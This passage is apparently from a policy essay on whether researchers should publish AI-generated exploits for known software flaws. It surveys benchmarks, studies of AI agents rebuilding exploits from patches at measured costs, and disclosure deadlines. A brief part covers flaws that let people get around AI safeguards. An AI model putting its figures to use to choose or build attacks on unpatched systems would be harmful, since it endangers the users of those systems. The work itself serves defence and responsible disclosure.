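People who test AI agents have another reason to keep the solutions private. A reference exploit shows that a task is possible, but once it is public, developers may train later models on it. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of four models. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the models solved at most about 13% of the tasks in either group and the newer groups contained no more than 142 flaws.

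How much safer a smaller release is depends on the type of flaw. For a memory error, turning a crash into control of a machine can take a lot of skilled work, so publishing only the triggering input leaves that work to the attacker. For the Lunary flaw, the request that triggers it is the attack, so releasing the triggering input means releasing the exploit. This is common in web applications, which accounted for 171 of the 428 CVEs that CVE-Genie reproduced.

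### What four projects publish

ARVO is the largest of the four collections, with 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects. For each one, Mei and colleagues publish the triggering input, the patch, and ready-made containers (packaged software that runs the same way on different machines) for the vulnerable and fixed versions. Nearly all are memory errors in C or C++ that cause a crash, so the collection contains triggering inputs rather than full exploits. The team wants researchers without a security background, such as people in machine learning, to be able to use it. On ethics, they say they used only public data from OSS-Fuzz and found no new vulnerabilities.

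CyberGym turns such material into a test for AI agents. It has 1,507 cases, of which 1,368 come from ARVO. An agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes that version but not the patched one. Wang and colleagues published the data and code for transparency and reproducibility. They argue that the risk is low because the material was already public and every flaw had been patched at least three months earlier. For the new flaws their agents found, they withheld the triggering inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed.

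Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) chose more dangerous material for *CVE-Bench*, 40 web vulnerabilities with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10, and built containers and a reference exploit for each. They say they did this because governments and companies need to know whether AI agents can attack real applications, and earlier tests relied on puzzles or short pieces of code. The grader checks for any of eight outcomes, such as a changed database or an unauthorised administrator login, however the agent achieved it. By contrast, CVE-Genie's verifier for Lunary runs one particular exploit script and is of little use without it. The CVE-Bench design is therefore better for teams that want to publish a verifier but withhold the exploit.

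NICE has only 56 vulnerabilities but deals with build decay most directly. Nguyen and colleagues publish short text recipes that specify every piece of software in the environment, which a user's computer then rebuilds. They chose recipes because people can read and review them, whereas a large machine image is opaque. They cite a finding that 99.5% of packages in Nix, the software system they use, could still be rebuilt more than five years later, though that figure covers ordinary packages. Some of the AI-written recipes passed on the researchers' machines but failed on an automated testing service, so the method is not completely reliable. The recipes include attack code, but it comes from exploits that were already public.

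All four projects provide environments, which most of the uses in the table require. CVE-Genie's release, by contrast, includes ready-to-use exploits but leaves out the saved virtual machines, so anyone who wants to test a scanner on these CVEs must rebuild the software from the logs or pay for another run.

Publishing finished cases also saves other people work. Zhu and colleagues spent between 5 and 24 hours on each vulnerability, so a team that reuses all 40 saves at least 200 hours. The saving is shrinking as AI agents take over this work. Nguyen and colleagues had a cheap model write NICE recipes for 110 CVEs, and it succeeded with 60 at an average cost of $0.73 per attempt. As reproduction gets cheaper, a public collection will be valuable less for the labour it saves and more for its careful checking and for giving everyone the same cases to compare results on.

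### Evidence of use

ARVO has the best record of use. Google has merged ARVO's reproduction component into OSS-Fuzz, and several teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for finding and repairing bugs automatically, tested their systems on ARVO. CyberGym could not have reached its size without it. But keeping such a collection current takes effort. The most recent full rebuild took about four weeks on a large server, and *CyberGym-E2E* takes new cases directly from OSS-Fuzz because ARVO does not add them regularly.

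AI developers use both agent benchmarks, CyberGym and CVE-Bench, to assess how dangerous their models might be. CyberGym results appear in the system cards (published safety and capability reports) of several Claude models, and the developers of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM also use CyberGym. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). The best agents scored 13% when the benchmark was released a year earlier.

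OpenAI's 90% was for version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, so the figure may be somewhat off. *CyberEvolver* describes later auditing work that found problems with how the benchmark judged success. Version 2.0 includes fixes for them.

The reuse of CVE-Genie is only limited evidence that published exploits help researchers, because two teams that drew on it could have done most of that reuse with a spreadsheet of its results and its source code. He and colleagues took 89 of their 200 test cases from its dataset, but CVE-Genie had failed on 79 of them, so there were at most ten finished exploits to reuse. They needed the list of CVEs and the record of which ones had failed, and they built part of their system, TAILOR, on CVE-Genie's code. Nguyen and colleagues drew their 110 test cases from CVE-Genie's list of 841 CVEs and kept only those that they believed already had a public proof of concept.

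Nearly all of this documented use is by researchers and AI companies. Ordinary users benefited most directly when Mei and colleagues reported unfixed flaws and when Wang and colleagues found 34 new ones, ten of which maintainers had patched by the time of the paper. Both teams found the flaws themselves, so these cases support doing this kind of research and only indirectly support publishing the results. Evidence that a released exploit led to a better detection rule or prevented an attack is much harder to find.

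### Would an inventory help more?

Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, doubts that most defenders need a tool like CVE-Genie. In an article by the software-security company ReversingLabs, Ellis argues that a good inventory usually helps more in deciding what to patch. This could be a record of the organisation's machines and their settings, or a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. Ellis considers CVE-Genie most powerful as an attack tool, but sees some defensive uses, such as separating theoretical flaws from those that are exploitable in a particular organisation, and checking commercial products that come without a list of components.

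Saad Ullah, the lead author of the CVE-Genie paper, replies in the same article that defenders should use the tool to find flaws in their own systems and patch them before attackers exploit them. This is realistic for a large company with a security team, but it offers little to a charity whose volunteer checks its server once a month. Even a large company has to know what software it runs before it can choose which CVEs to reproduce.

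Reproducing exploits is also a poor way to narrow down which patches are urgent. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security says in the article that attackers exploit less than 1% of all CVEs. CVE-Genie reproduced about half of those it tried, so AI agents can exploit far more flaws than anyone has time to treat as urgent. A test in a fresh virtual machine can't show whether a company's own settings expose the flaw. Frankie Sclafani of Deepwatch, another security firm, expects exploits to be valuable for rehearsing realistic attacks. This mainly helps organisations that can afford such exercises.

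A better reply to Ellis is that inventories depend on accurate information about flaws. In the libheif case, someone with a perfect inventory who relied on the OSS-Fuzz record would have believed for almost two years that the flaw was gone when it was still there. Mei and colleagues found the error by running the software. An inventory also can't show whether a patch works or whether a scanner misses flaws. Most organisations will never open a reproduction package, but they benefit if maintainers and toolmakers use one to correct the information that inventories are checked against. Maintainers and toolmakers mostly need environments and triggering inputs, so this reply does little to justify publishing full exploits or the system that writes them.

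## How much publication adds to what attackers can already do

Added help to attackers is what a release lets them do beyond what they could do without it. Estimating it means comparing two situations that differ only in whether the team publishes. In both, the CVE entry and the patch are public, attackers have the same skills and tools, and some organisations have yet to update. For one attacker and a chosen day after the fix, the added help is

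P(working exploit by that day, with the release) − P(working exploit by that day, without it).

In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups want to attack old Lunary servers, and 60 of them would have a working exploit within a month if the team published nothing. If publication raises that number to 95, it has given 35 more groups a working exploit and saved the other 60 some effort. The argument that "attackers already have it" overlooks those 35 groups, but attributing all 95 to the release would overstate how much it helped.

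### Two accounts of when disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), a law professor, argues that secrecy and disclosure each help security under different conditions. Soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships", and an army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and learns little from outsiders. Computer security experts say that there is "no security through obscurity", which suits open-source software because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publicity prompts programmers to fix them.

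The model behind this rates several factors as high or low, without numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, and it is high for most software. Anyone can install an old copy of Lunary and test attacks on it repeatedly without the owner of a real server noticing, so how the program fails is unlikely to stay secret.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that physical and computer security differ more than Swire allowed. People notice when someone steals a chair, but often don't notice when someone breaks into their computer. Defenders can't learn from attacks they don't notice, which weakens the case for openness. Unnoticed attacks also go uncounted, so every count of attacks is too low.

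Swire's argument gives less support to publishing reproduction packages than it first seems to. In that argument, disclosure helps because it reveals a flaw that somebody can then fix. With an n-day, the CVE entry has already made the flaw public and the programmers have already released a patch.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is about publishing AI research, but its framework fits exploits well. The two main factors on the attackers' side are whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to produce it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Some exploits take almost no skill to run, so publishing them can help even beginners.

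Defenders face the same two tests, and their gain also depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. For software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Programs that are hard to update, such as those inside hospital equipment, pose a similar problem.

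Shevlane and Dafoe would also have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and disregard two common justifications for publishing: that someone else would soon publish the same thing, and that the literature already contains most of it. This is sensible advice for a team racing its rivals to publish, but it is less convincing when a working exploit has been on the internet for a year, because a second copy then adds little whatever policy the field adopts.

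### Public exploit code and later attacks

Before AI agents, most flaws never got a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 CVEs over six years, using two widely used collections of exploit code. They found public exploits for 3,164 and estimated that about 4.1% of CVEs get one within a year. For flaws with a public exploit, the median time to publication was two days, but a minority took much longer, which raised the mean to 91 days.

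The 4% figure is probably too low for the kind of software that researchers reproduce. Ullah and colleagues found a proof of concept in the advisory for about half of the CVEs in their CVE-Genie study, but they included only flaws with a public patch and counted any proof of concept the advisory contained. The timing of public exploits is more informative than either share. If most appear within days, a team that publishes six months after the fix is rarely releasing something that someone else was about to publish. If a flaw still has no public exploit by then, the team's version may be the only one ever released.

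Defenders treat public exploit code as a warning sign. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service, uses it as one input when estimating how likely attackers are to use a given flaw in the next 30 days. This helps administrators decide what to patch first, but public exploit code may predict attacks without causing any of them. A flaw that gives strangers control of a popular server program will attract researchers who write proof-of-concept exploits and criminals who write their own, even if neither group looks at the other's work. Householder and colleagues did find that more severe flaws were slightly more likely to get public exploits.

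Researchers sometimes write a proof-of-concept exploit because they have already seen attacks. A public exploit also shows defenders what to look for, so they may record more attacks even if the true number stays the same.

*Responsible Exposure?* (2020), by Kenna Security, a company that sold software for ranking patches, analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days, and the early release did not seem to make companies fix the problem more urgently. The company's later report, *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, compared how quickly several hundred organisations patched with how quickly attacks spread from the first organisation to the last. When the patch came before the exploit code, defenders were ahead most of the time.

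This is mildly reassuring for anyone publishing an n-day exploit, because the patch has already been released. But attackers had used all 473 flaws, so the data can't show whether publication makes a flaw more likely to be attacked at all. The two groups of flaws also differ in other ways. Exploit code may appear before a patch because attacks have already begun or because the vendor is slow, and either would put defenders behind regardless of what researchers did.

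A better study would look for a jump in attacks just after an exploit's release, using exploits whose release date was unrelated to how dangerous the flaw was. Conference schedules might provide such dates. The researchers could also check whether the attackers' code contained parts of the published code. Without such evidence, nobody can say what share of attacks public exploits cause, though it is reasonable to believe they cause some.

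### How soon attacks come

Headlines about exploitation getting faster use several measurements that are easy to confuse. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Google's average for 2025 was minus seven days, compared with 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the exploited-vulnerability list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and shows the median time until a flaw joins that list falling from 8.5 days to 5.

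| Source | Latest figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Median of 80 days | From CVE publication until VulnCheck lists the flaw as exploited |
| Rapid7 | Median of 5 days | Time until CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| Help Net Security, on Google's data | Mean of −7 days | From the patch to the first exploitation, including attacks before any patch |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, takes the negative number to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. A researcher who publishes an exploit after the fix cannot have caused those attacks, so we can learn almost nothing about n-day exploits from the fall from 63 days to minus seven.

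Even when some attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched, a published n-day exploit could help those who start later. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more joined in afterwards.

The code behind VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* shows that the company's interval ends on the day it lists a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. The median covers every flaw listed in a given year, however old, so a change in the number of old flaws can move it.

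Garrity's other counts are less alarming. About 200 CVEs were added to the list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, so early exploitation has hardly changed. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* puts the share that attackers had exploited by the day of publication at 23.6% in 2024 and about 29% in 2025. That share then fell back to 23.4%. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% in six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%.

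Public exploit code also increased significantly in 2025, while attackers used about 1% of vulnerabilities (VulnCheck, 2026). If every additional exploit led to an additional attack, early exploitation should have risen too. This is only weak evidence against such a direct link, because much of the new code may be for programs that hardly anyone runs, and evidence of an attack often surfaces months later.

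### Rebuilding an exploit from the patch

Two years ago, it was plausible that AI would mainly help attackers who had a good description of a flaw and access to the best model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 15 known flaws. Given the CVE description and five attempts, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws, while GPT-3.5 and the eight open models exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4's rate dropped to 7%. They estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, against about $25 for a human expert. Their agent could search the web, so it may sometimes have found help from people who had already solved the problem.

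The result is dated, but it showed that public information about a flaw can be most of what an agent needs. Later researchers removed the web search and gave their agents only the patch. This is a realistic starting point. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which presents a system for writing PoCs from patches, includes a survey that found attackers and defenders commonly have only the patch to work from.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a hard target, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls everything else on the machine. They took 100 flaws from a Google programme that pays people for demonstrating working kernel exploits, so every flaw was known to be exploitable. For each flaw, their system built the kernel as it was one change before the fix. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, without internet access, then read the patch, wrote test programs and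 tried to crash the old kernel.

The agent reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws on the first run and 52 on the second. Retrying the failures raised the total to 64, and further attempts added none. On average, a case took 19 minutes and cost $4.02, including failures, or about $7 per success. The agent did about as well on flaws that developers had fixed after the model's training data ended, so it was probably not just remembering published exploits. It reproduced 29% of race conditions, where two operations must happen in a precise order, compared with 64% of the other flaws.

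Pu and colleagues also removed the commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain a change, and left only the code. The success rate fell from 56% to 39%. Maintainers can therefore make an attacker's work only a little harder by writing vague commit messages.

All these successes were crashes, which fall well short of control of the machine. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had an AI agent try to build ordinary-looking apps that could take complete control of an Android phone with its normal defences switched on. Android runs a modified Linux kernel, so they started with 10,301 Linux CVEs and narrowed them to 152 that might affect Android. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 38 of these and produced working exploits for 17. A separate program tested each app on a fresh virtual phone that the agent could not reach.

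The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321. The project cost $28,770 including the failures and the initial screening, or $1,692 per exploit. Ten of the 17 flaws had no earlier public exploit of this kind. When the researchers had the agent adapt nine of the exploits to real Google Pixel phones, it succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

So the cost of rebuilding an exploit varies enormously with the target and with what counts as success.

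| Test | What the agent had to achieve | Successes | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | The effect that the CVE describes, mostly in libraries and web software | 428 of 841 | About $5 |
| Pu and colleagues | A crash of the Linux kernel | 56 of 100 | About $7 |
| Shehada and Qian | Full control of an Android device | 17 of 152 | $1,692 |

Attackers may not even need the patch to develop an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose own agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the bug, before the fix was public.

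### Models that anyone can run

Everyone in the table used models that run on OpenAI's computers, where the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Open-weight models can be downloaded and run on people's own machines, where nobody else can see what they ask for. If only company-hosted models could rebuild exploits, publishing a finished exploit would give criminals a way around the company's safeguards. Both the safeguards and the release matter less if open-weight models can rebuild exploits too.

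The 2026 tests mostly support the second view for known flaws. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system that runs several open-weight agents in parallel. With the Chinese model GLM-5.3, it exploited 157 of the 869 cases in a benchmark called ExploitGym, at $20.91 per case. GPT-5.5, a closed model, exploited 129 at $35.43 per case. The cost per working exploit was about $116 for the open-weight system and $239 for the closed one. The result depends on the software around GLM-5.3 as well as the model, but attackers can build such software too.

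Shehada and Qian point out that benchmarks of this kind often give the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and switch off some of the usual defences. These benchmarks therefore test something close to what an attacker would do with a published triggering input. An 18% success rate means that withholding the full exploit still protects many users of software with memory errors, though less reliably than when turning such an input into an exploit needed a specialist.

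Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports more dramatic figures. Anyday gave GLM-5.3 only the advisory and the patch for each of hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. It says the model produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42, and that 80% of the working exploits had no public equivalent. Anyday does not give the exact number of attempts or say how many of the 200 went beyond a crash, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. It also has a commercial interest in the results, because it offers the exploits to defenders it has verified and gains if customers believe that attackers can already make their own. Still, the costs are in line with the independent tests, and the claim that an open-weight model can do this at all is believable.

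Open-weight models do less well without a patch to guide them. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best closed model found 116 new bugs, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. The gap was much smaller in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), where a specialised system identified which parts of a program the models should examine. The open-weight model GLM-5 exploited 35 of 54 flaws for $392, and leading closed models exploited 37 to 41 for at least $2,429. A reproduction package consists largely of good guidance, which seems to make up for much of a model's weakness.

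*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in tests of hacking ability, but warns against treating this gap as the delay that attackers face. A criminal group also has to obtain the model, set it up and get it to work on real targets. Even when the weights are free, someone has to pay for computers, engineering and checking, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out, and a cheaper model can cost more overall if it produces more false leads.

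### Whether cheap reproduction makes release harmless

These results suggest an argument for publishing. If anyone can rebuild an exploit for a few dollars, releasing one gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The argument has some force for a flaw like Lunary's, because an organised criminal group that wanted the script would hardly notice the $1.68 cost of a run.

But defenders can pay $1.68 as easily as attackers can, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask what both sides would have without publication. As exploits become cheaper to rebuild, the reason for publishing them weakens. The remaining benefits of publication come mainly from environments, triggering inputs and verifiers.

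The argument also treats an exploit someone could make as equivalent to one that already works. Shehada and Qian provide the best evidence of the difference. After the agent finished its 17 Android exploits, they had it adapt each one to two other kernel versions, starting from the files it had built up while making the original. All 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was $11.59 for a newer version in the same series and $32.51 for a neighbouring series, compared with $321 for making an exploit from the patch.

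The medians somewhat overstate the saving, because a few adaptations were expensive. On average, an exploit cost $382 to make, $65 to adapt within a series and $183 to adapt to a neighbouring series. For some targets, then, having a finished exploit only about halves the cost. The agent also had its complete working files, which contain more than a published script would, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of a full package than of the exploit alone.

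Avoiding failed runs makes a larger difference. Runs on the 21 Android flaws that the agent reproduced but could not exploit cost $20,692, or 72% of all the money spent. An attacker who knew which 17 flaws the agent could exploit could avoid that expense without seeing any code. A list of successes therefore gives attackers some help, as does Anyday Security's free public verdict on whether AI can exploit a given flaw. The list is also the result that readers of a scientific paper most want to check, so few researchers would agree to leave it out, but they should at least count it as part of what they release.

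An agent sometimes can't rebuild an exploit that a person has already written. Ten of the 38 Android flaws had public exploits, which Shehada and Qian kept from the agent. It produced its own exploits for seven of them and reached the $1,250 spending limit on each of the other three. Another run or a better model might have succeeded, but at the time of the test, anyone relying on this agent would have gained a great deal from the published exploits for those three.

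The components that look safest, environments and verifiers, are not attacks themselves but can still help attackers. Agents often fail while setting up the old software, and a ready-made environment removes this obstacle for an attacker's agent too. A verifier lets the agent check automatically whether it has succeeded. The benefits described earlier may well justify releasing both despite this help. Logs raise a further concern because people can train cheaper models on them.

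Publication also helps attackers who have no AI agent. Running a finished script against a list of old web servers takes far less skill than operating a system like CVE-Genie, even if the system is free. These attackers can use a published exploit but could not produce one themselves. AI will probably change which attackers benefit from published exploits, without eliminating the benefit. Someone who could not have adapted a kernel exploit in 2020 can now ask an agent to do it, and so gets more from the published code than before.

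How much publishing an exploit helps attackers depends on whether they want it. They use so few CVEs that most of CVE-Genie's 428 exploits will probably never interest a criminal. It is hard to tell which ones will, but attackers target some kinds of software more than others. Flaws in content management systems, the programs that run many ordinary websites, made up a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count. Exploits for web software are among the cheapest to rebuild, so a release mainly saves a capable group time, though it may give beginners everything they need for an attack. A published kernel exploit is useful to fewer people but saves each of them much more time.

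A team can measure part of this. It can give a current open-weight agent only the public record of a flaw, run it several times, and note how often it succeeds and at what cost, then repeat the test with the components it plans to publish. The difference is a direct estimate of how much publication adds for attackers who use agents. A team that has just reproduced several hundred CVEs already has most of the equipment. The test is best run shortly before release, because the estimate will go out of date within months as models improve. The estimate also doesn't cover beginners without an agent. For them, the team has to consider how much skill it takes to run the finished exploit.

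## Patches, disclosure and when to publish

Researchers who publish exploits for known flaws often follow the rule that publishing is safe once a CVE has a patch. Wang and colleagues defended CyberGym partly on this ground, and Ullah and colleagues limited the CVE-Genie study to flaws with a public patch. The rule is a sensible first filter, but users install a patch some time after its release, or never, and a published exploit works on their systems until they do.

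A more careful procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that a fix exists, that it works, and that people can install it in the versions they actually run.
2. Estimate how many users have installed it.
3. Look for anything in the package that the public doesn't already know, and contact the maintainer privately about it.
4. Set a publication date, flaw by flaw if the risks differ.
5. On the day, check that nothing has changed, then publish.

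### Whether people can install the fix

The developers of open-source software usually fix a flaw in the source code first (the "upstream" fix) and put out a new release later. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which package Linux with thousands of other programs, then prepare their own updates. Most administrators wait for the distribution's update, so an upstream fix alone protects few people.

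In April 2026, Linux developers simplified a piece of the kernel, removing a flaw that had let any ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Their note made the change look like routine tidying. About a week later, according to Red Hat, a service run by the security company Theori posted a proof of concept called Copy Fail. A team following the "patched is safe" rule could have posted the same exploit, even though distributions had little reason to rush out a change that looked routine.

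Some public flaws have no fix that most people can install. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that Anthropic says it exploited to take full control of certain servers. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still lacked fixes when the article appeared. Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026) reports that six other Linux flaws became public the same month, one with a working exploit but no fix in the kernel's source.

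A team should therefore find the first release that contains the fix and look up the flaw in the main distributions' security trackers. It should also run the package against the fixed version, as Chen did. If the exploit still works there, the patch is incomplete and the package contains a zero-day, so the team should stop.

### How many systems stay exposed

Counts of released fixes are much easier to find than counts of installed ones. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic reports that by 2 November 2026 it had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Some reports were only days old, so the share will presumably rise. The company cautions that even a released patch may not be widely installed. Kenna Security's data on several hundred organisations measure installation, but they presumably come from companies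 organised enough to keep such records, and volunteer-run servers are likely to be patched more slowly.

A team can roughly estimate how many systems still run a vulnerable version. Some package registries publish download counts for each version, and internet-scanning services count servers that reveal which version they run. But automated builds inflate download counts, and scans miss servers on private networks. Distributions also often add a fix to an old version without changing the main version number, so a scan can count a safe server as vulnerable.

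An invented example gives a sense of what waiting achieves. Suppose 10,000 servers run the vulnerable version on the day of the fix. A fifth of them will never update. Among the rest, half of those still vulnerable install the fix every 30 days. The number exposed after *t* days is then

E(t) = 2,000 + 8,000 × (1/2)^(t/30).

The table also gives the result if halving takes 90 days instead of 30.

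| Days after the fix | Still exposed, halving every 30 days | Still exposed, halving every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 6,000 | about 8,350 |
| 90 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 180 | 2,125 | 4,000 |

If servers update quickly, delaying publication from day 30 to day 90 protects 3,000 of them, and delaying it to day 180 protects only 875 more. If they update slowly, the delay from day 90 to day 180 protects 2,000. In either case, no delay helps the 2,000 other servers that will never update. Their owners would benefit more from a release that leaves out the exploit.

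To estimate the harm, a team has to multiply the number of exposed servers by the increase in each server's chance of being attacked. If publication raised that chance from 5% to 8%, a release on day 30 would lead to about 180 extra attacks in the fast case (6,000 × 0.03), compared with 90 for a release on day 90 and about 64 on day 180. The three-point increase may shrink over time as attackers write their own exploits, which would make a late release safer still. Publicity might also prompt some owners to update sooner, but Kenna Security's findings give little reason to expect this.

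### Telling the maintainer about anything new

A package built from a public CVE can easily contain information that isn't public. The exploit may work on a version that the CVE entry lists as safe, or have a worse effect than the entry describes. An agent may have noticed a second bug while working on the first, and the only record may be a line in its log. The team should treat any such finding as a new vulnerability.

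There are two main traditions for handling a software vulnerability. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, so users are warned immediately and the vendor cannot quietly ignore the problem. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor or maintainer privately and allows time for a fix before publication. This private period, called the embargo, usually has a deadline after which the details come out regardless, because a vendor that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have less reason to fix it.

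Many projects state where to send a report in a SECURITY.md file or their README, as CNCF's *Handling vulnerability reports* (2026) recommends. A good report contains the affected versions, a runnable case, the proposed publication date and, if possible, a suggested patch. A team with several hundred reproductions might have dozens of new findings to report, some of them to the same few volunteers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending a large batch.

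### The deadlines in current use

For years, 90 days was the best-known disclosure deadline, largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. From 2021, the team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, waited another 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users could update. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a vendor that patches on day 47, so the details are published on day 77.

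In July 2025, Project Zero announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publicly name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It kept its existing deadlines. Big Sleep, Google's project for finding flaws with AI, tried the same policy.

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero adopted a new disclosure policy called "Full 90", under which it publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The policy also removes the extra wait after a patch. Silvanovich argues that AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also changed the policy because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year,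 and can't keep negotiating with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

For the vendor that patches on day 47, publication would come later, on day 90 instead of day 77, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. For the one that patches on day 83, it would come earlier, on day 90 instead of day 113, leaving users a week to update. Under the 30-day rule, the details would be published well before either patch was ready. Vendors warned Project Zero that an immediate cut could expose users in this way. They also feared that tight deadlines would lead companies to fix reported bugs before more severe ones, or cause some to stop trying to meet deadlines. The gradual schedule is Silvanovich's answer to these concerns.

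Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports made from 1 January 2027, the period falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. The company says different people now find the same bug more often, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for three months. Unlike Google, Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing full technical details, but it has cut that wait from 45 days to 30.

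| Organisation | Usual deadline for publishing | After an early patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until 13 November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, since then | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | No change to the date |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Full details 30 days after the patch |
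| Transluce | Generally no more than 60 days | No fixed wait |

Both companies allow exceptions. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and aims for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. Project Zero has made rare exceptions for problems such as Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

The table includes Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, because a package can also expose a flaw in the AI model that helped make it. For example, an agent log might reveal a way around the model's safeguards. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, treats a technique that defeats a model's safeguards in general as a security vulnerability, and Transluce normally tells the developer first. For behavioural flaws, such as a tendency to flatter users, Transluce decides case by case whether advance notice would help.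 AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluators, requires them to publish and follow disclosure rules, and the policy is meant to meet that requirement.

A deadline gives vendors a reason to act only if they expect the finder to enforce it. In the weeks after Anthropic's dashboard opened, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day limit. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it still had overdue high- and critical-severity reports, and gave those maintainers another 30 days. The extension helped overloaded volunteers, but a vendor that had rushed to meet the original date might reasonably regret the effort.

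### Flaws that nobody will fix

Some maintainers never answer, and some projects have no maintainer left. If a project does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator, an organisation that contacts vendors on researchers' behalf. If that fails, Anthropic publishes when the deadline expires. A small research team can do the same and should keep a record of each attempt to make contact, since it may later have to show that it tried.

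The team can disclose a flaw in abandoned software without publishing an exploit. Users need to know that no fix is coming and what they can do instead, such as switching off the affected feature, blocking access from the internet or moving to a maintained alternative. A working exploit adds little to that advice and stays dangerous for as long as anyone runs the software. The best default is to publish a warning, withhold the exploit and reconsider releasing it after six months or a year.

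Other flaws are in software that is actively maintained but can't be fixed quickly. The fix may require changing a technical standard that many products share, or updating industrial equipment that operators can rarely switch off. For these flaws, Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with the vendor. Flaws in open-weight AI models are even harder to fix, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Transluce may therefore withhold information that would mainly help malicious users of such a model.

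### Exploitarium

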